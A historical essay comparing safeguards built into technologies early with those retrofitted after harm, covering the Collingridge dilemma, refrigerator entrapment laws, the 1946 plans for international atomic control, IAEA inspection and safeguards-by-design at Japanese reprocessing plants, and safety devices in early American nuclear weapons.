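# Building Safety and Ethics into a Technology Early or Adding Them After Harm, in Nuclear and Computing History

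## Two ways to make a technology safe, and why timing matters

Designers can build safeguards into a technology while they are developing it, or someone has to add them later, when the technology is in use and has usually hurt somebody. Nuclear weapons, reactors, computers, commercial software and artificial intelligence have all acquired safeguards in both ways since 1945. Adding safeguards early is sometimes cheaper and more effective, as engineers and policymakers often claim, but designers must know what the danger will be and be in a position to do something about it. They often lack at least one of these.

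### Four terms

A *built-in safeguard* is a protection that designers put into a technology during development, before wide use. For example, an architect might include an enclosed fire stair in the plans for an apartment block.

A *retrofit* is a protection added to a technology that is already built or in use. The household refrigerator is a good example because its dates are clear. Until the mid-1950s, according to UL Standards & Engagement, an American standards organisation, refrigerators typically had latches that opened only from the outside. Children climbed in to play, the door shut, and they suffocated. In 1951 California made it illegal to discard a refrigerator where children could reach it, and in 1953 the state required owners to remove the door or latch before discarding one. Congress passed the Refrigerator Safety Act in 1956, and its rules required every refrigerator sold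 from October 30, 1958 to open from the inside. Manufacturers usually complied by replacing the latch with a magnet.

Taking the door off an old refrigerator is a retrofit. The magnetic door was also a late addition to the technology as a whole, even though factories built it into each new unit, because latched refrigerators were already common by 1958.

Children continued to die in the older refrigerators. In *Effectiveness of Measures to Prevent Unintentional Deaths of Infants and Children* (1985), the epidemiologist Jess Kraus counted 84 children who died in refrigerators or freezers in California between 1960 and 1981, in 59 separate incidents. The death rate began to decline steadily only in the late 1960s, perhaps because refrigerators built in the 1950s lasted about 15 years. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) recorded 96 such deaths from 1973 into the 1980s, including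 eight in 1983, 25 years after the rule took effect.

Kraus cautioned that stricter enforcement of the disposal law, closer supervision by parents or a change in how children played could also have contributed to the decline. Still, none of the California incidents from 1972 to 1981 involved a refrigerator made under the new rule, although an informal survey in 1983 found several of the newer models at one Los Angeles County dump.

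*Inherent safety* comes from a system's basic design or physics, not from devices attached to it. Kraus gives an example, plastic dry-cleaning bags, without using the term. From 1959 California required a printed warning on thin bags large enough to fit over a child's head. Kraus suggested putting small holes in the plastic instead. The holes let air through whatever adults do, while a warning protects a child only if an adult reads it and acts on it every time.

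A technology is *entrenched* when so much depends on it that changing it is slow and costly. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is a familiar example. New railways have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connect to, even where their engineers preferred another, according to the entry on *path dependence* in EH.net's encyclopedia of economic history. Owners of existing lines are reluctant to change gauge unless their neighbours change too.

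### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) sets out Collingridge's two starting conditions in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to prevent them.

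Early in a technology's life, the design is still easy to alter, but nobody knows enough about the social consequences to justify altering it. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge put it (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The early difficulty is a lack of information, which Collingridge called the "prediction horn" of the dilemma. The later one, which he called the "control horn", is a lack of power, meaning the practical ability to make a change happen.

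Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but it could not have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time he wrote, the damage was obvious but hard to reduce quickly.

A weakness of the argument is that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, as Liebert and Schmidt note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010). This matters because the same date can be both. For the refrigerator, 1958 was late in the appliance's history but early for every unit that had not yet left the factory.

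The power problem also starts early. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, notes that the benefits of most innovations tend to be concrete, immediate and available to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone. The people who stand to gain therefore usually know who they are from the start and can organise, while those who will be harmed often do not yet know it.

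Entrenchment then makes the imbalance worse, and it does so through several mechanisms.

One reason a mature technology is hard to change is that technologies develop around each other, so changing one means changing many others. Switching cars to a different fuel, for example, requires different filling stations and a different supply chain.

Sunk costs also make a technology harder to change. In strict economic logic, money already spent on a plant should not affect whether its owner replaces it. But keeping the plant costs only what it takes to run, while replacing it means paying the full price of construction again, so a safer design has to be much better before the owner switches. Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge thought made this problem worst: long lead times, large units, heavy capital requirements and reliance on specialised infrastructure.

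Standards work differently, because they can keep a technology from changing even when every owner would prefer to switch. A railway that converts to a better gauge on its own loses its through traffic. All the lines would have to convert together, and somebody has to pay for the coordination as well as for the track.

Habit is the hardest of these to measure. The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard its standard example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). According to the summary on AcaWiki, he argued that the spread of touch typing locked in the familiar layout, because a better layout had little chance once typists had trained on another. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, observes that critics have seriously contested the facts of this and David's other cases. It seems safe to believe that trained users resist retraining, but it is much less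 certain that they have kept a clearly worse keyboard in use for a century.

Late control is still possible. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges, regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road before they began cleaning them up, and then largely caught up. Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and undo, though critics doubt that anyone can estimate the value of that flexibility in advance.

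### Accidents, misuse and purposes

People use "safety" for at least three different aims, and a technology can do well on one while failing another.

Safety in the narrow sense is protection against accidents. The refrigerator latch was a safety problem because nobody meant any harm. Security is protection against deliberate misuse, which involves an opponent. A burglar looks for whatever a lock's designer missed, and a lock that was good enough last year may fail once burglars learn how to defeat it. The two aims can also conflict. A fire exit has to open at a push for people inside but stay shut to people outside.

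The information problem is probably worse for security than for accidents. Accidents begin with the first users, so people can start learning from them right away. Serious attackers may not appear until a technology is valuable enough to attack, and by then it may also be entrenched.

Ethical review is a third activity, in which people ask what a technology is for, whom it will affect and whether those effects are acceptable, even when everything works as planned. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, gives the example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. The machine cut harvesting costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output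 rose, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. No malfunction or sabotage caused this, and Winner knew of nobody who thought the developers had plotted it. Lawyers for a group of farm workers still sued the university, arguing that it was spending public money to benefit a few private interests.

Winner separates the decision whether to adopt a technology at all from the decision about which features to give it, and such a review can address both. Features can often change later. In the 1970s, for example, disabled Americans forced widespread redesign of buses, buildings and pavements that had shut them out, more through neglect than intent. The decision whether to adopt is much harder to reopen once people have built their working lives around it.

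Good safety work can itself raise ethical questions, as research on refrigerator entrapment did. The federal design standard for refrigerators drew on experiments by Bain, Faegre and Wyly (1958), reported in *Behavior of Young Children Under Conditions Simulating Entrapment in Refrigerators*. The researchers put 201 children aged two to five into a specially designed enclosure and tested six release devices. They developed two of the devices during the study, after watching how the children behaved. Some children made little or no effort to get out, which a designer needs to know. The philosopher Chris Bertram, who reproduced the study's abstract in *Research ethics* (2008), doubted that a modern university ethics committee would approve such research.

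### Five questions for comparing cases

The refrigerator, the plastic bag and the railway are simple cases. Reactors and language models are not, and comparing them takes some fixed points:

1. Was the danger known in time?
2. Did a workable safeguard exist at a bearable cost?
3. Did someone with power over the design have reason to require it?
4. Was a new generation of the design beginning?
5. Did rivalry or secrecy penalise delay?

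These five questions are our own way of comparing cases, not an established theory. They split Collingridge's two problems into parts that a historian can check against dates and documents. They overlap somewhat, and favourable answers to all five would not guarantee that a safeguard arrived early.

"In time" means before the technology is entrenched, which may be well after the first sale. A new device does not always bring a new kind of danger. A new factory process may emit pollutants whose behaviour chemists have understood for decades, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts most of the big successes in environmental regulation as cases of this type. Croy similarly argues that an observer in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car.

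Knowing about a danger early is not enough to prevent harm. Doctors and lawmakers recognised the danger of plastic bags in the late 1950s, at about the time dry cleaners began using them, yet California chose a printed warning. Kraus counted 109 deaths from garment bags in the state between 1960 and 1981, and about 40 more from plastic sheeting, mostly sheeting that parents had used to cover crib mattresses. Deaths from the bags fell significantly during the 1970s, while the smaller fall for sheeting could have been chance.

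Safeguards can be more or less workable. The federal rule for refrigerators, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), counts a door as opened when a trapped child needs little or no further effort to escape. Yet Kraus pointed out that the standard allowed 15 pounds of force to release the door, and that a significant proportion of the children in the 1958 tests could not push that hard.

The people who can change a design often aren't the ones who have a reason to change it. The buyer of a new refrigerator was seldom the parent of the child who climbed into it at a dump 15 years later, so manufacturers had little commercial reason to give up the latch. Congress had the authority to require a change, and after enough children had died, it also had a reason to use that authority.

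A new generation of a design is a good time to add a requirement, because engineers are already redrawing the product and the change costs less than it would halfway through a production run. But the old generation stays in use. In 1973, a federal regulation set design standards for infants' cribs, including the spacing of the slats, to stop babies from strangling in them. Kraus found no significant fall in these deaths in California through 1981, contrary to a CPSC claim that the standard had cut injuries and deaths by 40 per cent. He suspected that families were keeping their old cribs for a long time and that some of the new ones had other hazards.

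Rivalry and secrecy are on the list because Collingridge named both as obstacles to changing course. As Genus and Stirling report his account, competitors can become so committed to one path that they compete only to go further along it and stop looking at alternatives. Secrecy rules shield the key facts from outside criticism. Croy argues that haste can also be reasonable when a technology is meant to solve an urgent problem. Rivalry was a mild obstacle for refrigerator makers because one federal deadline bound them all, so no firm lost ground by complying. Rival governments have no legislature above them that could set such a deadline.

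## International control of atomic energy, from the plans of 1945 to inspection today

In 1946 the United States proposed a supranational authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. No other country had atomic weapons yet. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode written with AI governance in mind, puts the American stock at about seven bombs at the end of that year. This was probably about as early as anyone could have tried to control a weapon that already existed. The attempt failed within months, and over the next half-century governments added weaker controls one at a time, mostly in response to a failure or shock.

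### Warnings before Hiroshima

Some physicists foresaw the political problem of atomic weapons before anyone had tested a bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised it with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. He predicted an arms race and wanted the Americans to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating. Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

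In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior American science officials, advised Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the underlying science secret for long or make itself safe by building more bombs than everyone else, and that only an international agreement would protect it. The committee therefore opposed a surprise attack on a Japanese city, which it thought would destroy the trust needed for an agreement, and suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The United States bombed Hiroshima about eight weeks later.

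These forecasts held up well. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had usually said from November 1945 onwards that it would need twenty years.

The information half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's effects early on, was unusually mild for the few people who knew about the bomb. But because the project was secret, hardly anyone else could work on how to control the bomb, and serious planning began only after it became public in August 1945.

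### The plan of March 1946

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The committee enlisted a group of consultants, who finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, drafted most of it.

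The consultants thought that inspections would fail to hold countries to a promise to develop atomic energy without making weapons. Power programmes and bomb programmes need much the same uranium and many of the same plants, and they diverge quite late. If the plants are legal, an inspector has to prove that somebody is diverting part of the output, or guess the government's intentions. The inspector is also likely to know less about the plant than the people running it. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos, notes that the consultants therefore wanted any control agency to be at the forefront of the technology. An agency that only policed other people's work would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

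Their solution was to make the plants themselves illegal in national hands. They divided atomic work into "dangerous" and "safe" activities:

- Dangerous activities were those with military applications. They included mining and refining uranium and thorium, and producing *fissile material*, the uranium-235 or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and carry out all of this work, wherever it took place.
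- Safe activities included most research and the running of power stations. Countries could keep these, using fuel that the authority supplied, under its licence and inspection.

An inspector who found a national plant for making fissile material would then not need to show what it was for, because the plant itself would be a violation.

The consultants wanted the authority to spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, none would gain a decisive lead. The authority's scientists would also study weapons, since otherwise they might miss a new way to make one. The United States would hand over its facilities in stages and keep operating them until the authority existed. The plan was vague about what would happen to the existing bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, since some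 Americans wanted the bombs destroyed and others wanted the United Nations to have them.

The plan also depended on uranium being scarce. If the authority held all the ore, a country that knew how to make a bomb still couldn't make one. This seemed realistic in 1946 because geologists knew of only a few rich deposits, such as the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. Summerscales recounts that by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be much more abundant, and owning all the mines was no longer practical.

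### The hope of denaturing

The line between safe and dangerous work depended on a technical proposal of Oppenheimer's called *denaturing*. The consultants hoped to mix an isotope unsuitable for bombs into reactor fuel. The fuel would still generate power, but nobody could make an effective bomb from it without first removing the added isotope. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes, which are versions of the same element with different masses, because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

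The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 acknowledged that a country could remove the denaturant from nuclear material, although this would require complex installations and considerable scientific skill. It also allowed that later discoveries might make denatured material usable in weapons without removing the denaturant, and said that the dividing line between safe and dangerous activities would need constant review.

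Other scientists and Groves criticised the idea soon after the report came out. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it was speculative, that it has not proved correct, and that people could plausibly have foreseen this in 1946. The idea does work in a limited way for uranium, because most power reactors run on fuel too dilute in uranium-235 for a bomb, though a country with an enrichment plant can concentrate it again. There is no barrier as dependable for plutonium, which forms in all such reactors as they run.

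Without denaturing, a power reactor fits both of the plan's categories, safe and dangerous. Either the authority has to own every reactor, or inspectors have to watch reactors that belong to national governments, an arrangement the consultants had set out to avoid. The plan would probably have run into this problem even if every government had signed it.

### What Baruch changed, and why Moscow refused

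President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives generally would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. The plan he presented in June 1946 kept the Atomic Development Authority but reduced its role, leaving most mining and refining to private companies under inspection.

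He also made the plan much tougher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He wanted the process to begin with a survey of uranium resources, including those in the Soviet Union.

The veto got most of the attention at the time, though it was probably the least important issue. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight, regardless of the voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that his position on the veto was essential, which left him little room to give it up.

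The order of the steps gave the Soviet Union a better reason to object. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards. Its cards were American ignorance of how much uranium it had and how far its scientists had got. Baruch was asking it to reveal this information before the United States decided whether to continue. If the Americans walked away after the survey, they would have lost very little.

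Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered the American plan with one that put disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would therefore disarm before anyone could reliably check on the Soviet Union. Historians believe that the Soviet Union proposed the plan mainly as propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept it. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

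A more basic problem lay behind both refusals. To be sure that the Soviet Union had no hidden bomb programme, the Americans would have needed access to much of its territory, and Soviet leaders saw foreign inspectors with such access as a danger in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without looking like an existential threat to the Soviet Union.

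### Sincerity, secrecy and the scientists

Many influential Americans supported international control in 1946, but for different reasons. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan. Stimson had argued for an agreement in September 1945, just before he retired, when the position carried little risk for him. Byrnes took up cooperation after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets, and he created the Acheson-Lilienthal committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy away from Congress. Baruch and his advisers expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, so they preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions. By mid-1946, both the Truman administration and the Soviet Union were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

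Zaidi and Dafoe call such people "cautious or cynical cooperators". They argue that because these people tend to be powerful, advocates of a radical proposal may need their support, but should expect to lose it as soon as circumstances change.

Secrecy did more damage than insincerity, or at least its damage is easier to document. Groves controlled the flow of atomic information and could win arguments by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the files. He was confident of a long American monopoly partly because of an effort, which he did not disclose, to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough ore anyway, but the secrecy rules kept them from making their case to the people deciding policy.

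Military planners also did not know how many bombs the country had. A war plan of January 1946 named 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 196 bombs, many times the number that existed. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were. The government was deciding whether to trade away its lead without knowing how large the lead was or how long it would last.

Secrecy also made the public easier to frighten. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring, and support for international control fell sharply among officials and voters. Many people believed there was a single "atomic secret" that a spy could steal. Scientists tried hard, with little success, to explain that the basic physics was already public and that the difficult part of making a bomb was industrial.

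Only the scientists on the committee could have designed the plan, and most of the committee's members learned how atomic energy worked from Oppenheimer. Their dependence on him may help explain why denaturing became so important to the plan. But the scientists were outside the small circle around Truman that made the decisions. Baruch's appointment surprised them, and they found no effective response. Many of them were also busy in 1946 with a separate fight over whether civilians or the military should control atomic energy at home, which left them less time to examine the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts should be central to drafting such proposals and that they need political skill as well as technical knowledge.

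### Could any version have worked?

One reading of these events is that the consultants' plan had a chance of being accepted and Baruch ruined it. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but rejected the Baruch Plan at once. Oppenheimer partly shared this view. In 1948 he wrote that Soviet refusal was an essential part of why the effort failed, but he also blamed his own government, which he thought had never raised the matter directly with the Soviet leadership and had called for openness while guarding its secrets. He called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

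The opposing view is that no version could have succeeded, and Zaidi and Dafoe come close to it. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. American support was shallow, and the two governments were already in conflict over Europe and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result. Success would have required something like Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status.

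Zaidi and Dafoe note that they had much less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American, and that this is a single case. Still, the pessimistic view seems more convincing. The Soviets objected mainly to foreigners inspecting their territory, and that objection applied to the March version as well as the June one. Baruch's changes gave Stalin easy grounds for refusing, but he probably would have found other grounds without them.

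This history fits poorly with the idea that control is easy if it comes early enough. Although the danger was plain and the technology was very young, two rival governments each feared what the other would do during the transition to international control, and the proposed safeguard was partly a guess.

### Inspection arrives in stages

The next proposal came after the United States had lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain had followed in 1952, a few weeks before the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to share nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. His speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna.

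Summerscales describes the IAEA as a weaker version of the authority the Americans had proposed in 1946. Its main job is to oversee material and plants that belong to others. Governments settled for inspection partly because uranium had become too plentiful for anyone to own it all. Oppenheimer's group had considered inspection inadequate on its own.

Nuclear safeguards, in the IAEA's sense, work much like a financial audit. The operator of a plant measures its nuclear material, the government declares the results, and inspectors check them. The basic calculation is:

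opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

The difference is rarely zero, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks in pipes and filters. Inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than these causes can explain. They also use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits, and they compare the plant with its drawings to look for undeclared routes by which material could leave.

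Early inspections were basic. The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium and uranium from used fuel, in 1969 at West Valley, New York, when the plant was already running. According to Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, the inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and wrote down the readings for themselves.

France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and governments expected other countries to follow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, while the five that had already tested them kept theirs and promised to negotiate on disarmament.

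The treaty widened the scope of inspection. Earlier agreements with the IAEA usually covered particular plants or shipments. The treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept a *comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreement*, which allows inspection of all the country's nuclear material in peaceful use. The model text for these agreements, which dates from the early 1970s, also protects the countries under inspection. It requires the IAEA to avoid hampering economic development or interfering unduly with the operation of plants, as *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design* (Bjornard, Bean and colleagues, 2010) points out.

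In practice, inspectors spent most of their time checking what governments had declared, which could miss a great deal. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted regular inspections, but after the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered that it had a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, a site that the IAEA visited routinely.

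The IAEA responded in 1997 with the model Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it reports on a wider range of activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also visit places where the country has declared no nuclear material, often at short notice, and take environmental samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work. The protocol is a separate agreement, so a country can belong to the treaty without accepting it. The protocol came 27 years after the treaty took effect and half a century after Oppenheimer's group warned against relying on inspectors to catch a government running illegal programmes alongside legal ones.

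Soviet leaders resisted on-site inspection for decades, but satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling eventually let each side learn a good deal from outside the other's territory. This eased part of the problem that had divided Washington and Moscow in 1946. By then the two countries had built enormous arsenals. Summerscales puts the number of weapons produced worldwide between the early 1950s and the mid-1980s at well over 50,000. The IAEA's inspections were never meant to reduce those arsenals. Engineers were meanwhile fitting the weapons with safety devices.

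### Designing a plant for its inspectors

For much of this period, operators did not have to give the IAEA design information for a new plant until six months before start-up. By then the builders had finished, so any equipment the inspectors wanted had to be retrofitted.

The IAEA had little or no say in the design of the reprocessing plant at Tokai in Japan, which began operating in 1978. Ehinger and Johnson report that the first attempts to add inspection equipment proved either unusable or inadequate. In 1987 the agency began a 28-item improvement plan that took about ten years. It never managed to add some equipment. Engineers concluded that an automatic sampling system acceptable to inspectors would be too intrusive and expensive to install, and they found it nearly impossible to run data cables through the finished building.

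*Safeguards by design* means trying to avoid this by planning for inspection from the start of a project. Its hardest test has been Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant in northern Japan designed to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, compared with about 100 at Tokai.

Larger plants are much harder to audit. A small German plant that handled about 30 tonnes a year produced about 300 kilograms of plutonium. At the same ratio, Rokkasho would produce about 8 tonnes. An illustrative 1 per cent error in measuring that flow would amount to 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Experts recognised early on that accounting alone, however careful, could not reliably detect a diversion at Rokkasho, so inspectors would also have to monitor the process continuously.

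Planning for this began in 1987. From 1988 to 1992 LASCAR, an international group of more than 50 specialists funded largely by Japan, worked out what inspecting such a plant would involve. The IAEA set up a project office for Rokkasho in 1991.

The early start allowed inspectors to trace critical pipes and recheck a sample of the equipment before builders sealed the cells, the shielded rooms that would later become too radioactive to enter. Inspectors also helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks so that the volume of liquid could be determined from its level. The operator built scale models of equipment whose contents are hard to measure while it is running. The plant has its own laboratory for inspectors' samples, more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems, and about 70 camera systems. Together, these allow inspectors to follow most of the nuclear material from the arrival of used fuel to the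 finished product, which Tokai's inspectors could not do with the equipment they inherited.

Much was still settled late, though. Japan supplied preliminary designs early enough to change them, but the operator's contracts made changes very difficult. The IAEA had never inspected a plant of this kind and could not yet say what it needed, which limited the value of meeting early.

Some problems appeared only in the finished plant. The operator had built a full copy of the tank in which it would measure dissolved fuel, so that it could run tests in advance. But during commissioning, air bubbles collected under protective sheaths inside the real tank and caused false pressure readings. Workers had to cut the sheaths away, which took considerable time and money.

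Other problems came from starting the work too late. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, give the example of the computer system that collects inspection data, which the IAEA began so late that the operator had to change the format of its own reports. They describe designing data systems after a plant is nearly complete as "a costly and frustrating experience" for everyone involved.

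To save money and space, the LASCAR specialists had recommended early on that the IAEA share some measuring equipment with the Japanese authorities or the operator. Shared equipment needs *authentication*, which is proof that the data came from the right instrument and that nobody altered it on the way. Most of the shared systems at Rokkasho were designed with little or no authentication, and adding it raised their total cost significantly. Johnson and Ehinger concluded that separate instruments might have been better where there was room. Early planning had helped to lock in an assumption about costs that later proved wrong, a small example of the information problem in Collingridge's dilemma.

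The published accounts do not settle how much money early planning saved. Neither paper on Rokkasho gives a sum, and both have the same two authors, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. There is also no plant of the same size built without early planning to compare it with. In 2009 Ehinger and Johnson still described the system's success as something they expected.

Bjornard and colleagues reproduce a more precise estimate from the US Department of Energy that about 70 per cent of a project's lifetime cost is committed by the end of conceptual design, meaning only that early decisions largely determine later spending. The estimate is for large projects in general and does not measure the cost of nuclear safeguards. It is a good reason to discuss inspection early, but it doesn't show how much a particular retrofit would cost.

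The case for early planning rests mainly on the experience at Tokai and Rokkasho, which is detailed and fairly persuasive. Running a cable through an unfinished wall is easier than running one through a radioactive building. The savings may be large, but nobody has shown how large.

Countries with comprehensive agreements must accept inspection, but planning for it during design is voluntary. When American researchers consulted nuclear companies in 2009, the companies supported such planning on condition that it stayed voluntary and benefited everyone involved. Their caution is understandable, because the plant's owner pays for the extra engineering, while a design that needs fewer inspector visits saves the IAEA money. Bjornard and colleagues found that owners had no motivation to include the IAEA's costs when they compared designs. Owners do have some reason to cooperate, since a badly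 planned inspection can interrupt production.

The IAEA has relied on persuasion. It publishes guidance in seven parts, covering a plant's life from the first plans to decommissioning. *Safeguards by Design*, an article Whitlock wrote for the agency in October 2022, presented small modular reactors as a new opportunity to plan for safeguards early. These reactors are smaller than conventional ones, and many use unfamiliar fuels or fuel supply arrangements. Interested governments were sharing design information with the IAEA through a support programme, and the agency said that developers were considering safeguards while the designs were still changing. Companies that hope to sell one standard design in many countries may have more reason to do this than the builders of a single large plant, because a late change could affect every unit they have sold.

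## Safety devices in American nuclear weapons since 1945

American engineers first kept nuclear bombs from exploding by accident by leaving each one incomplete until shortly before use. In the late 1950s the armed services began to receive weapons that were always complete and so lacked this protection. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, developed a replacement safeguard between 1968 and 1972, but nearly half of the stockpile still lacked it in 1990.

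### Bombs kept in pieces

An early atomic bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion while its fissile material was outside it, so its safety during that time did not depend on a switch or procedure working. Crews assembled the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs on the Pacific island of Tinian just before the missions, and a green plug kept the electrical circuits safe until someone replaced it with a red one. Later designs let the crew insert the nuclear material during the flight. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) calls such weapons inherently safe until assembled.

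An accident first tested this protection in February 1950, when a B-36 bomber flying from Alaska to Texas developed mechanical trouble over British Columbia. The crew dropped its bomb in the Pacific and bailed out. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, an account by the Sandia engineer Weaver, reports four similar accidents later that year and more than 30 further accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. The early accidents carried no risk of a nuclear explosion because the weapons had removable cores.

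The *sealed-pit* designs of the late 1950s had the fissile core, or pit, permanently in place. They needed less maintenance, exposed handlers to less danger and were ready for immediate use, which mattered to an air force that expected very little warning of an attack. But they removed the safeguard of keeping the core separate from the rest of the weapon. A sealed weapon is always capable of a nuclear explosion, so safety depended on switches that kept electrical power away from the parts that set it off.

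Many of the switches worked from an ordinary electrical signal supplied by the aircraft, so a short circuit or a loose wire could turn them. A crew member could also turn them by bumping the control or playing with it when bored. Engineers also developed sensing devices that would close a circuit only when they detected the acceleration or air pressure of a real delivery. When Sandia proposed these devices for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the weapon less reliable.

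Specialists call this the "always/never" problem because a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. Any part added to prevent an unwanted explosion could also fail and stop the weapon from working when ordered. The Army's objection therefore had engineering merit, though it also suited a service that cared most about readiness.

Weaver, drawing on a history by the journalist Eric Schlosser, describes a Defense Department study of how much risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was acceptable. The study assumed that the public would tolerate such explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and it recommended limits of one chance in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. A second study put the chance of an accidental hydrogen-bomb explosion at one in five per decade if the weapons were loaded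 onto aircraft.

### What the crashes of the 1960s showed

The Air Force kept bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air around the clock for much of the 1960s. Some of the bombers crashed, and the weapons' designers learned new things about the weapons from the crashes.

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from the aircraft as it broke up. One hit the ground at full speed and broke apart. The other came down on its parachute with little damage, much as it would have in an attack. On one of the bombs, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms. A switch still set to "safe" kept the firing signal from the explosives. In a 1969 memo, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones wrote that this simple switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". He also knew of several flights on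 which shorted wires or human error had left such a switch in the wrong position.

Goldsboro showed that a bomb falling from a broken aircraft goes through nearly the same conditions as one dropped on purpose, so a device that senses those conditions cannot distinguish an accidental release from a deliberate one.

The accident also exposed a problem with retrofits. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better, but the Air Force had not yet installed the kit. After the crash, bombs of that type came off deployment until they had the new parts. Stevens, who later headed Sandia's nuclear safety department, knew of no procedure for checking whether units in the field installed such kits on time.

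In December 1964, a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana, struck a concrete box and caught fire. Parts of all five weapons burned. According to Donnell, engineers learned from such accidents that a single crash can combine fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity, and that they should assume these will come in the worst possible order.

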